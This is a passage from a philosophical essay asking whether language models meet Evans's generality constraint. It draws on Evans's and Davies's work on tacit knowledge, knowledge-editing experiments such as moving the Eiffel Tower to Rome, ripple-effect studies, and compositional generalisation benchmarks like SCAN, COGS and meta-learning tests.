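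Nobody could speak an infinite language the way Sam speaks this one, because nobody could have infinitely many separate dispositions. Evans chose a small language to show that there could be other evidence that a speaker doesn't understand a language the way Sam does. We need such evidence for language models too. Their storage is limited, so they must reuse something, but this doesn't tell us what they reuse.

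### Learning, loss and change

Evans first considered how a speaker learns a new name. Suppose a speaker understands the twenty-five sentences that combine the names a to e with the predicates F to J, and then hears Ff and Gf, which contain a new name, f, in circumstances that make their meaning clear. Wanda should now understand Hf, If and Jf without having heard them, because she already has states for H, I and J and has just acquired one for f. Of the new sentences, Sam should understand only the two he has heard. If he also understood the other three, a defender of T1 could add a special assumption to explain it, but would still have to explain why he came to understand exactly those three. Evans concluded that this sort of learning would not refute T1 as an account of the speaker, but would make it "extremely implausible".

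He then turned to loss, through forgetting or brain damage. If Wanda loses her state for a, she loses all ten sentences about John and keeps the other ninety, whereas Sam can lose "John is bald" and keep "John is happy". There are about 1.73 × 10¹³ ways to choose ten sentences from a hundred, and only twenty of them consist of all the sentences containing a particular word. If ten sentences disappeared at random, the chance that they would form one of these twenty sets would be about one in 870 billion.

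Damage isn't always random, though. Sam might store each sentence on its own sheet of paper in a filing cabinet, with one drawer for each name. A fire in John's drawer would then destroy all ten sentences about John. But no drawer contains all the sentences about baldness, so the cabinet could not easily explain a pattern in which some injuries remove everything about John and others remove everything about being bald.

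Evans also suggested studying how speakers hear sentences. Wanda has to hear Fa as containing a, whereas Sam can treat it as a single sound. Psychologists can test for perceived structure. In Ladefoged and Broadbent's click test, for example, listeners hear a click during a sentence and report where it came. This evidence is less useful for language models because their input is already divided into tokens, so every model receives "kettle" as a separate item, however it then processes the word.

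Evans did not discuss changes of meaning, but they provide a similar test. Suppose everyone starts using *a* for John's brother. Wanda has to change one state, and her understanding of all ten sentences changes with it. Sam has to learn ten new meanings, and he might learn only seven. Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, credits this kind of evidence to Martin Davies, who developed Evans's account in 1987. On her summary, people who abandon one belief that depends on a tacitly known principle should also abandon the others, and people who change one should change the others in a correlated way.

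| | Sam, with a hundred states | Wanda, with twenty states |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to one state | loses one sentence | loses ten sentences |
| Hearing a new name with two familiar predicates | understands those two sentences | understands the name with every predicate she knows |
| A name comes to denote someone else | relearns ten sentences one at a time | changes all ten together |

Evans thought the decisive evidence would be a causal explanation of how the speaker understands sentences, presumably in terms of the brain. We could then check whether the same state appears in the explanation for every sentence containing a. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, thought Evans had the order wrong, since evidence about learning and loss would determine which theory of the brain to accept. With a language model, researchers can record every activation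 and alter any weight, so they are much closer to the explanation Evans wanted. But Wright's point still applies to some extent. To tell which of a model's numbers make up its state for kettles, if it has one, researchers have to find out what happens to its sentences about kettles when those numbers change.

### The twenty-first axiom

Wright noticed that T2 has twenty-one axioms but Wanda has only twenty states. She has no state for the axiom of combination because Evans built combination into her other states. Her knowledge of the name *a*, for example, is already a tendency to judge sentences that join *a* to a predicate. Wright objected that this makes the axiom redundant in an account of what she knows, although T2 would be useless without it.

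Wright also objected that Evans defined the dispositions in terms of one another. We can't say what it is for Wanda to know the name *a* without mentioning her knowledge of predicates, or what it is for her to know a predicate without mentioning her knowledge of names. Wright granted that this reflects something true about understanding words, but he thought a good description of a disposition should specify when the disposition will operate, without assuming other dispositions of the same kind.

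The missing state matters for language models because a model could have a single state for each word but no general way of combining them. It might combine "kettle" with temperatures by one mechanism and "bath" with temperatures by another. Destroying its state for "kettle" would still remove every sentence about kettles, as with Wanda, but a new name would not automatically combine with the predicates the model already had. Experimenters therefore have to test how a model combines words as well as how it represents them.

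Wright himself proposed treating speakers somewhat like homing pigeons. We could explain how a pigeon finds its way home by designing a program that works out which way to fly from whatever the bird can sense, and then investigating how the bird's body carries out the program. Wright saw no reason to expect a separate physical state for each of the program's principles. If he is right, a system could process sentences word by word without having twenty states that an experimenter could remove one at a time. A neural network could realistically work this way, since the same weights help to process many different words. So if damage to a network never removes exactly the sentences containing one word, that doesn't show that the network is like Sam.

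### Davies and causal systematicity

Davies applied the idea of tacit knowledge to neural networks in 1990. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains that Davies wanted a notion of knowledge between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A traditional program can know explicitly that Paris is the capital of France by storing the statement in a database and looking it up. A system conforms to a rule if its outputs fit the rule. Budding imagines a network that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. Its outputs might fit both the rule that animals with pointy ears are cats and the rule that animals with slitted pupils are cats. A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils could show which rule fits better, but not what inside the network is responsible. Tacit knowledge requires an internal cause that corresponds to the rule, though the system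 need not contain a statement of the rule.

Davies called his main condition causal systematicity. Some transitions from inputs to outputs share a pattern, such as those from sentences containing a to judgements about John. A system is causally systematic relative to such a pattern if it has a component that "operates as a causal common factor to mediate those several transitions". Wanda is causally systematic relative to both names and predicates, and Sam is relative to neither. Someone with ten states, each holding ten unrelated facts about one person, would be causally systematic relative to names but not predicates. So a claim that a system is causally systematic needs to specify the pattern.

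Davies also required that the system's inputs and outputs represent something. Budding calls this semantic description. Davies further required that inputs of the same kind share a property that makes the system process them in the same way. For Wanda, this could be the sound of the name a. Davies called this second condition syntactic structure, although it concerns physical properties of the input rather than grammar.

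Davies thought that many neural networks could not meet this last condition, because their representations are distributed. Each item corresponds to a pattern across many units, and each unit is part of many patterns. The pattern for "coffee" may differ a little between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", because context affects it. If the inputs about coffee have no property in common, nothing ensures that a single mechanism processes them all. He concluded that such networks lack causal systematicity, and therefore lack tacit knowledge.

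This argument concludes too quickly that there is no common cause because there is no identical pattern. A vending machine uses the same mechanism to accept coins that differ slightly in weight and wear. A neural network could likewise have one mechanism that responds to a range of similar patterns. But Davies's argument does show that we can't assume such a mechanism exists just because the same word appears in both phrases.

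### Budding's case for transformers

Budding accepts Davies's conditions of semantic description and causal systematicity, but relaxes the condition of syntactic structure. She thinks it's enough if a network places inputs with similar meanings close together, so that it can recognise them and process them by a shared mechanism. Transformers do this through embeddings, which are lists of numbers that tend to be similar for words with similar meanings. She thinks transformers also meet the condition of semantic description, because the words that go in and come out refer to things by convention.

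Budding could claim more for transformers in one respect. A token's embedding doesn't depend on its context, so at that stage "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" meet even Davies's stricter condition. Davies's worry is then whether the later layers respond in the same way to "coffee" once the surrounding words have altered its pattern.

However, closeness is not a very good guide to shared processing. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings, and "hot" and "cold" occur in very similar contexts. A network that treated all nearby patterns alike would confuse them. A successful network has to ignore some small differences and respond to others, and we can only find out which by experiment.

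### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Budding relies on an experiment by Meng, Bau, Andonian and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Given the words "The Eiffel Tower is located in", a language model should predict "Paris". To find where a model stores this fact, the researchers corrupted its activations until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activations a few at a time to see which ones brought "Paris" back. This method, called causal tracing, pointed to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) in the middle layers. An MLP is a small network within each layer that processes the list of numbers at each position separately, whereas attention moves information between positions.

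Meng and colleagues suggested that an MLP works like a lookup table. The key is a pattern that represents the subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and the value is a pattern that carries information about it, such as its location. To test this, they changed the model's weights so that the key for the Eiffel Tower would retrieve a value associated with Rome instead. In the simplest version of such an edit, a matrix of weights W turns a key k into the value Wk. If the experimenter wants the value v* instead, the new matrix is

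W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Here kᵀ is the key written as a row, so kᵀk is a single number, the key's squared length. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v*. For any other key x, the output changes by (v* − Wk) multiplied by the ratio (kᵀx)/(kᵀk), which measures how far x points in the same direction as k. If a paraphrase of the original prompt produces a key with a ratio of 0.9, the output changes by nine-tenths of (v* − Wk). If the ratio is zero, the output doesn't change. The method that Meng and colleagues used, rank-one model editing, also adjusts for the keys that the MLP commonly receives, to change their outputs less.

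The edits changed the model's answer to the original prompt and usually to paraphrases of it, and mostly left unrelated facts alone. When the researchers edited the model to place the tower in Berlin, it wrote that someone walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. Budding argues that we would expect these results if the model were causally systematic. If its answer to each prompt had a separate cause, the edit would have changed only the answer to the prompt the researchers used. She calls the evidence preliminary, because some edits failed to carry over to paraphrases or affected unrelated facts, and because the model, GPT-J, was an early one.

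Budding's argument is convincing for the various ways of expressing a single fact. But in Evans's example, Wanda's state for a contributes to her understanding of ten sentences that express ten different facts about John. A model could use one state for every paraphrase of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and an unrelated state for the fact that it is made of iron. The model would be causally systematic in Budding's sense, but it would resemble Sam, with a state for each fact instead of each sentence. The small effect of the edits on other facts doesn't help decide whether a model is like this, because a store of separate facts would give the same result.

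The key-value account suggests something closer to Wanda, since the key belongs to the tower and not to any particular fact about it. If the same key retrieved the tower's location, height and material, the model would have one state that contributed to many thoughts about the tower, assuming that it had thoughts at all. Destroying the key should then stop the model from producing any information about the Eiffel Tower. The equivalent of Wanda's predicates would be a state for being in Paris that the model used for both the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. The experiment that changed the tower's location in the model was not designed to find either kind of state.

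### Ripple effects

Someone who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would expect to find it in Italy, and would add it to a list of sights to see in Rome. Researchers call such consequences of editing a fact in a language model ripple effects. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran, Yoran and colleagues (2023) introduced RippleEdits, a set of tests for these effects, and found that prominent editing methods often failed to update related facts consistently. The tests cover only a small fraction of an edit's possible consequences, and leave out those that take more than two steps to work out.

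The formula for a simple edit suggests one reason for these failures. An edit to a fact about the Eiffel Tower affects other keys to the extent that they resemble the tower's key. A prompt about the sights of Rome has a different subject, so its key may not be similar, and the model may go on listing the Colosseum and the Trevi Fountain but not the tower. The edit spreads according to numerical similarity between keys, which need not match the logical relations between facts.

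*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) likewise traces ripple effects mainly to correlations among the model's internal representations. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) found that how well an edit carries over to a related fact correlates with GradSim, a measure comparing the weight changes that training on each fact would produce. Logically related facts often appear together in text, so their representations may well be similar too. An edited model can then state the right consequences without inferring them from the new fact.

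The tests for ripple effects are also more demanding than what Evans required for tacit knowledge. He distinguished tacit knowledge from belief with the example of a rat that avoids a food that has made it ill. A person who believes that a food is poisonous may avoid it, keep someone else from eating it, give it to an enemy, or take a little every day in the hope of becoming immune, but the rat can only avoid it. Wright adds that if the rat moved the food to a rival's feeding place, kept it from its young and slipped some into the experimenter's tea, we might begin to take the idea of rat beliefs seriously.

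Beliefs serve many purposes and combine with other beliefs. Evans thought that tacit knowledge of a language does neither, since it is insulated from the rest of what a person thinks. So the absence of ripple effects doesn't refute Budding, who claims only that models have tacit knowledge. A state that determines a model's answers about where the Eiffel Tower is, across many paraphrases, without affecting its answers about Italy or Rome, fits Evans's description of tacit knowledge fairly well.

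But such a state would be a poor candidate for a belief, and Evans applied the generality constraint to beliefs and thoughts. In the same paper, he connected the constraint with inference. A person uses the same general capacity to understand what follows from John's being bald and what follows from Harry's being bald, and Evans called this capacity mastery of a concept. Evidence that a model has tacit knowledge therefore does little to show that it meets the constraint.

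Failed edits are not strong evidence that a model lacks concepts, either, because the edit may have missed the relevant state. Budding discusses this problem in connection with *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which repeated the experiment and found that editing other places in the model worked about as well as editing the place that causal tracing had picked out. A successful edit at one place therefore doesn't show that the fact is stored there. A model might hold the same fact in several layers, or a change in one layer might override the information that the others supply. Either way, an edit could leave the tower's old location in some parts of the model and put the new one in others. The edited model's inconsistent answers would then reflect the damage done by the edit, and the original model might still have had a common cause for all its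 statements about the tower.

A successful edit can also be weak evidence that a model has concepts. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) proposes optimising an edit jointly with its neighbourhood of related facts, and another method, ChainEdit, uses chains of logical rules to spread an edit. Both could be useful for keeping a model's answers up to date. But if the editing method works out that the tower must now be in Italy and writes this into the weights as well, the model's consistency comes from the method. An edit would be better evidence of concepts if it changed only the model's state for the tower's location, and the model then placed the tower in Italy and among the sights of Rome.

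## What behavioural tests can show about recombination

Editing a trained model can damage the states that researchers want to study. Another way to tell Sam from Wanda is to control what the system learns from, without editing it. Computer scientists test neural networks in much the same way as Evans proposed testing a speaker who learns a new name. They write a small grammar that generates every sentence of an artificial language with its correct interpretation, train a network from scratch on some of the sentences, and test it on the rest.

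Suppose a network's training data include "The bath is empty" and "The kettle is hot" but never mention an empty kettle. If the network interprets "The kettle is empty" correctly, it can't be repeating something it has read, whereas a chatbot might be. In a controlled test the researcher also fixes the correct answer in advance, so a reply doesn't pass just because it sounds apt.

A held-out sentence can still be very similar to the training sentences, in which case a model's success on it is weak evidence of recombination. Researchers need a way to judge how much a held-out sentence differs from the training data.

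### Hadley's levels

In 1994, Robert Hadley distinguished three levels of systematicity. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) uses these levels to assess later tests. A system has weak systematicity if it can process new combinations of familiar words, as long as each word appeared somewhere in training in the grammatical position it has in the new combination. For example, after learning from "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim", it can process the new sentence "Mary loves John", because "Mary" has already appeared as a subject and "John" as an object.

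A system with quasi-systematicity can do the same when one sentence contains another. If its training also included "Jim says that John loves Mary", it can process "Mary says that Jim loves John". Each word in the inner sentence must still have appeared in the same position in some simple training sentence.

A strongly systematic system can also process words in positions they never occupied in training. Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025), in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, give the example of a learner who has never encountered the name Mathilde as a subject but can process "Mathilde knows Sigurd and Sigurd knows Olav". Hadley thought this level was closest to what people do.

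Evans's constraint is also closest to strong systematicity, because someone with a concept of Mathilde can think of her as knowing people as well as being known by them. The grid of kettles and baths needs only the weak kind, since "kettle" is always the subject. But Hadley's levels measure how far a learner generalises beyond its training, whereas Evans's constraint concerns which thoughts a thinker can have, however it acquired them. Sam has no gaps in what he understands, because he learnt all hundred sentences one by one, but he would fail to understand a sentence left out of his training.

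### SCAN

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, the best-known of these tests. SCAN pairs 20,910 commands, made from 13 words, with sequences of actions. For example, the correct response to "jump opposite left and walk thrice" is to turn left twice, jump once and walk three times. Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time. They tried 180 variants, trained each one five times, and left different commands out of training in different experiments.

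| Commands held out of training | Best average accuracy on them |
|---|---|
| a random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| every command that needs more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| every longer command containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| every longer command containing "jump" | 1.2% |

The networks did very well when the test commands were chosen at random. One got about 93% right after training on only 4% of the commands, or roughly 840. But a random split leaves few gaps in the training data. Even when Lake and Baroni trained a network on 2% of the commands, every test command without "and" or "after" had occurred in training, eight times on average. Vegner and colleagues suspect that the random split tests only weak systematicity.

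The commands containing "jump" come closest to Evans's test. The training data included "jump" only on its own, but "run", "walk" and "look" in every kind of command. Someone who understands "run twice" and learns what "jump" means should understand "jump twice" straight away, but the networks almost never got such commands right. Their success with "turn left" has little to do with understanding the phrase. Commands such as "walk left" also require a left turn, so the networks had produced that action in many contexts before the test.

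Even the network's successes were odd. In a typical run, it got 45 of the "turn left" commands wrong, and in all of them one side of the command was just "turn left" or "turn left thrice". It got "jump right and turn left twice" right but "jump right and turn left" wrong. It's hard to imagine a person understanding the longer command but not the shorter one.

Lake and Baroni also measured how similar the network's activations were for different commands, on a scale where 1 means that two patterns point in the same direction. The closest command to "run" was "look", at 0.73. The closest to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15, so the network had not learned to treat "jump" as the same sort of word as the other verbs. When they added some longer commands containing "jump" to the training data, accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38% with eight added commands, 78% with sixteen and 88% with thirty-two.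 Wanda, by contrast, understood a new name everywhere after learning it from two sentences.

A follow-up, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), tested new arrangements, such as "jump around right", of words that had all occurred in longer commands. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) reports that the follow-up found considerably more evidence of generalisation but still concluded that the networks did not learn the rules. *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) found that SCAN did not always test the kind of generalisation it was designed to test. Vegner and colleagues take this last paper to show that a model can score well on SCAN using simple tricks that require no structured representations.

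### COGS and its notation

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen 2020) tests a much larger part of English. The network has to translate sentences into logical formulas. "A cat smiled" becomes cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁), which means that x₁ is a cat and x₂ is an event of smiling that x₁ performs. The training data contain 21 deliberate gaps. For example, "hedgehog" occurs only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", and the network later has to translate "The baby liked the hedgehog". Kim and Linzen trained transformers and recurrent networks on about 24,000 examples. The networks got 96 to 99% of ordinary new sentences right, but only 16 to 35% of the sentences that tested the gaps. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights often got quite different scores.

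The networks did better on lexical generalisation than on structural generalisation. Lexical generalisation puts a familiar word into a familiar structure, as in the hedgehog example, while structural generalisation involves a new structure. In training, phrases like "on the plate" modified only objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate". The networks then failed almost every time on sentences like "The cake on the table burned", where the phrase modifies the subject. They also failed on sentences nested more deeply than those in training, even at the three to five levels that people can follow. Millière and Buckner report that later transformers reached nearly perfect scores on lexical generalisation but still failed almost completely on structural generalisation.

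*Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) plays down the lexical successes, arguing that they amount to learning how to fill fixed templates. A network could do this with one reusable state for each word and a separate routine for each sentence pattern. Wright's objection to Evans left open the possibility of such a system, which has Wanda's states for words but no general way of combining them.

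*ReCOGS* (2023) found that three incidental details of the formulas had a large effect on the scores, which weakened what had looked like strong evidence from the structural failures that neural networks can't build meanings from parts. One detail was the numbering of the variables, which follows the positions of words in the sentence, counting from zero. In "Noah ate the cake on the plate", the cake is x₃. In "The cake on the table burned", it is x₁. Since modified nouns in the training data were always objects, they never had such a low number. A network could have learnt how "on the table" modifies a noun and still written the wrong formula, because it had never had to attach a modifier to x₁.

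ReCOGS loosened this link between position and number, removed unnecessary symbols from the formulas and separated the effect of a sentence's length from that of its nesting. These changes preserved the formulas' meanings, but Vegner and colleagues report that the same models did much better on structural generalisation. They conclude that a model's success or failure on COGS tells us little about its ability to recombine. More generally, they cite evidence that tests meant to measure the same ability rank the same models in different orders. One reason may be that the tests measure different things. Hupkes and colleagues distinguish five, including whether a model recombines known parts, whether it copes with longer inputs than it has seen, and whether its answers stay the same when a word is replaced with a synonym.

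### How varied the training data are

It remains puzzling that a network can recombine a word in one test and not in another. Wold and colleagues suggest that it depends partly on how varied the training data are. They used a version of SCAN with eight verbs, in which every command has two parts joined by "and" or "after". In training, one verb never occurred in one of the parts, and in the test it always did. They then varied how evenly the eight verbs were spread over the other part, measuring the spread by its entropy:

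H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p₈ log₂ p₈)

Here p₁ is the proportion of training commands with the first verb in that part, and so on for the other verbs. The entropy is zero if the same verb always occurs there, and it reaches its maximum, 3 bits, if all eight are equally common.

Transformers, recurrent networks and convolutional networks all did poorly at 1 bit of entropy, improved as the entropy rose, and could recombine the withheld verb when it was high. Giving the transformer 6,000 distinct commands instead of 3,000 made little difference, and neither did making the networks larger. At the same entropy of 2 bits, the transformer was close to 100% accurate when all eight verbs occurred, some of them rarely, but only about 80% accurate when four verbs occurred equally often and the other four never did. Wold and colleagues also tested a network whose design treats all verbs as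 interchangeable. It solved the task at every level of entropy, but only because its designers had specified by hand which words were verbs.

So networks with no special design can learn to use a word in positions where they have never seen it, if their training data is varied enough. This is encouraging for language models, whose training text is far more varied than any version of SCAN. Wold and colleagues do not claim that their result extends to natural text. If it did, we would expect a model to recombine "kettle" more reliably than a technical term that occurs only in a few stock phrases, whereas Evans's constraint applies to all concepts alike.

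### Learning a new language each time

Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a standard transformer on 100,000 tiny languages instead of one, a method they called meta-learning for compositionality. Words changed their meanings from one language to the next, so memorising them would not help. Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional-ARC*, illustrate the method with invented words that stand for coloured circles. If "dax" stands for a green circle, "dax fep" for three green circles and "zup" for a red circle, then "zup fep" should stand for three red circles. The network reads the examples and the question as a single input and has to produce the right circles.

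The network's weights stayed fixed after training, so it had to work out each new language from the examples in its input, much as a chatbot picks up a task from examples in a prompt. Lake and Baroni compared seven models and found that only theirs was both as systematic and as flexible as people. Millière and Buckner add that it matched human accuracy and made some of the mistakes people typically make. GPT-4, a much larger model without the special training, got 58% on the same task.

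Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested the published model more thoroughly. In the language they used, "thrice" triples a colour, "after" swaps what comes before it with what follows, and "surround" puts one colour on both sides of another. In each test, they held out one colour, whose name the model saw only on its own. The model did well when the held-out colour filled every slot in "_ surround _ after _ thrice". When a familiar colour filled the first slot, the model gave the intended answer for fewer than half of the possible assignments of colours to words. They then tried a hundred random questions in the same language. The model answered 51 correctly under every assignment of colours to words, and 25 under none.

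The model got 62% on the "surround" question when the researchers held out green and 16% when they held out yellow, although the choice of colour should not matter. Its training had included rules for repeating a colour between two and eight times, but it could not learn to repeat a colour once or nine times. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new models without fourfold repetition, the models could not reliably learn that either, even though their training included threefold and fivefold repetition.

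Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, questioned how new the test languages were. If we ignore which words carried which meanings, 179 of the 200 test languages used a combination of rules that had already occurred in training. The model could therefore have scored well by remembering patterns of rules and filling in the right words. The paper also reports test languages in which the model got only about half the answers right. In the worst of these, it treated the word for "twice" as if it meant "thrice".

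People might make similar mistakes, since they aren't perfectly systematic either, and Lake and Baroni set out to match people. Goodale and Mascarenhas concede that nobody has tested people on their new questions, though they strongly suspect that people would do better. It would be surprising if people who had learnt to repeat a colour three times and five times could not manage four. But even if people made similar mistakes, the effect of colour would count against representational recombination. If the model had a single state for "surround" that made the same contribution each time, we would not expect the answer to depend so heavily on whether the held-out colour was yellow.

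Goodale and Mascarenhas's more basic objection is that Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a neural network could behave systematically. They asked why no mind understands "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine minds whose language has exactly four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. Listing the four would be the simplest way to store the language, but it would not explain why every such mind had all four. For Fodor and Pylyshyn, a training method that sometimes produces a systematic network also fails to explain why all minds are systematic.

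Evans's requirement applies to one thinker at a time, so a single network could meet it even if other networks of the same design did not. Anyone using these tests to assess a language model should decide whether they are asking about that model or about its design.

### Combining transformations of shapes

Mondorf and colleagues tried meta-learning on pictures. Each puzzle in their test shows coloured shapes on a ten-by-ten grid, before and after a change. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle. In one puzzle, L-shaped objects might move down a square, green objects might flip over, and objects that share a grid with a certain grey shape might grow. The examples show what happens to objects that meet one or two of these conditions, and the model has to predict what happens to an object that meets all three.

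They trained a small transformer, with 5.7 million weights, on about 83,000 puzzles. They tested it only on sets of three changes that it had not had to combine in training, which avoids much of Woydt and colleagues' objection to the earlier test. It solved 78% of the test puzzles exactly in their main comparison, and averaged 87% when they repeated the experiment with different sets held out. When they removed the examples that combined two changes from its training, its average fell to 21%. This suggests that the model relied heavily on having seen some of the changes combined, rather than building up the combination from single changes.

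Mondorf and colleagues gave the same puzzles to three general-purpose models. GPT-4o got 1% right, Gemini 2.0 Flash 2.7% and o3-mini 0.5%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much more capable ones have replaced them, so the scores don't indicate what current models can do. The failures are also hard to interpret, because the models received the grids as rows of numbers and may just have been bad at reading pictures in that form.

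Another version of the test, which helps to separate these explanations, gave the models three examples of the full combination, so they only had to copy a change they had already seen. o3-mini got 64% right, which suggests that it could read the grids reasonably well but could not work out the combination from its parts. GPT-4o got only 22% right, so much of its trouble may have been with reading the grids.

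### From behaviour to representations

Vegner and colleagues call a test valid if a model can pass it only by having the level of systematicity that the researcher means to test.

| Test | Behaviour | What follows about the model's representations |
|---|---|---|
| faulty | systematic | nothing, since the model may have used a shortcut |
| valid | systematic | good evidence that they recombine, if Fodor and Pylyshyn are right about what systematic behaviour requires |
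| valid | not systematic | either they don't recombine, or they do and something stops the model from using them |

Vegner and colleagues give an example of a faulty test from animal research. An animal sees a pair of objects, such as two red shapes, and must choose the matching pair, for example two blue shapes rather than one red and one blue. Researchers took success to show that the animal grasped the relation of sameness. Later experiments found that some animals solved the task by responding to how varied a set of items was, without comparing the items. SCAN's random split has a similar weakness, because a network can do well on it when nearly every part of a test command has occurred in training.

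Passing a valid test is much better evidence, but its strength depends on whether Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that systematic behaviour requires systematic representations. If they were, a network that passes must have representations that recombine. But the debate is partly about whether they were right. A network that behaved systematically without such representations would refute them, and Vegner and colleagues say that finding one would be a significant theoretical breakthrough. Researchers could recognise such a network only by looking inside it, as some have begun to do with models trained on tasks like these.

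Failure on a valid test is ambiguous because most tasks need more than one ability. Developmental psychologists face this problem when an infant doesn't search for a hidden toy, because the infant may not realise the toy still exists or may just not be interested in it. In a neural network, one part could combine representations correctly while a later part produces the wrong answer. Vegner and colleagues describe a transformer whose activations contained the information needed for a new combination, although the model did not use it. COGS was supposed to be a valid test, but in some cases it probably measured how well networks could number variables.

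### Models with unknown training data

All of this assumes that the researcher knows what the model has learnt from. The companies that build commercial models don't publish their training text. Without it, nobody can say whether a combination is new to the model, or which of Hadley's levels a given sentence tests. Vegner and colleagues think that claims of strong systematicity may have to be limited to models that researchers train themselves.

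A related problem is contamination, where test questions or close variants of them appear in the training data. Millière and Buckner give it as one reason why models pass a benchmark and then fail trivial variations of it. SCAN and COGS are particularly exposed because they are on the public internet with their answers. A commercial model that solved SCAN perfectly might have learnt the rules of the language or might have seen the answers in training. Even without contamination, a model trained on trillions of words has probably encountered most English sentence patterns, so it's hard to find a structure that is new to it.

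Researchers can get round part of this problem by inventing words or rules, as in the test on which GPT-4 scored 58%, because no model has read a sentence containing a newly invented word. The word does have to be new, though, and "dax" has appeared in research papers on this subject for years. An invented word can also be too easy to translate. If a user tells a model that "blick" means "empty", and the model writes sensibly about blick kettles, it may just be treating "blick" as another spelling of "empty" and drawing on what it has read about empty kettles. A stricter test would give the word a meaning that no existing word or stock phrase has, and teach it through a few examples instead of a definition.

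Unknown training data make failures harder to interpret as well. If researchers train a network themselves and it fails on "jump twice", they know that it was trained on "jump" and "run twice", and can check whether it gets those right. If a commercial model fails on an unusual combination, it may have had too little training on one of the parts, or its later training may have taught it to answer such questions in a way the test doesn't allow for.

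Definitions raise the same problem. A model has probably read a definition of most concepts many times, so being able to state one is weak evidence that it has the concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) compared models' definitions of concepts with their use of them. Models often defined concepts from literature, game theory and psychology correctly but then failed to recognise or produce examples. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, and then completed a poem in that scheme with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

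Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams test people well because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Almost everyone who can explain a rhyme scheme clearly can also recognise one, so an examiner can ask for the explanation alone. A model may misunderstand concepts in ways people don't, and a clear explanation would then be much weaker evidence that it understands. A January 2026 talk, *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?*, likewise describes the successes and failures of current models as unlike those of any naturally intelligent system.

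Someone with the concept of an ABAB rhyme scheme uses it both to explain the scheme and to write a poem that follows it. A model that can do only one of these may, like Sam, have separate states for the definition and the poems. Or it may have a single state that it fails to use when writing poems. Rhyme is a poor test of which explanation is right, because it depends on how words sound and the model receives only tokens. The failures in game theory are harder to explain this way.

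## How vectors can contain reusable parts

If a model uses the same state to represent emptiness in both kettles and baths, that state must appear somewhere in the vectors, or lists of numbers, that make up its activations. We can point to the words in a sentence, but it is much less obvious how a list of several thousand numbers could contain representations of a kettle and of emptiness that the model could reuse separately.

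On Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition, a representation has constituents only if its parts also represent things, so the numbers in a vector don't automatically count as constituents. A network could represent a cup by a pattern across a hundred units without any single unit representing anything, much as one pixel of a photograph of a cup isn't a picture of anything. Even units that did represent something, such as having a handle, would not be constituents in their sense. "Has a handle" may belong in a definition of "cup", but it isn't part of the word "cup" in the way that "Mary" is part of "John loves Mary".

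### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two machines that can infer A from "A and B". One writes expressions on a tape, and whenever it finds an expression of the form "P and Q", it writes P. The other is a small network in which activity in a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". The expression on the tape contains an A, but the network's "A and B" node has one only in its label, which makes no difference to what the network does. The tape machine's rule also lets it infer C from "C and D", whereas the network would need two more nodes and another connection.

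Fodor and Pylyshyn called systems like the tape machine Classical. A Classical system's complex representations have parts whose contents help determine the content of the whole, and the system's operations respond to this structure. The physical counterparts of the symbols must also cause the system's behavior.

They then posed a dilemma for connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with neural networks. Suppose a network represents "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" by two nodes with no parts in common. It could then have either node without the other, just as a tourist with a phrase book can learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Such a network doesn't explain why human thought is systematic.

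If the network does have shared parts, and operations that respond to how they are arranged, Fodor and Pylyshyn would say that it is a symbol system built out of network units. On this view, it might explain how the brain implements the mind's symbols, as electronics explains how a computer runs a program, but it would not be a rival theory of the mind. McLaughlin's *Systematicity redux* (2009) restated the dilemma two decades later.

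This is less of a problem for a language model than for a theory of the human mind. A model that implemented a symbol system would recombine its representations as thoroughly as Evans's constraint requires. Evans did not require symbols, so a model that recombined its representations in some other way could also meet the constraint.

### The binding problem

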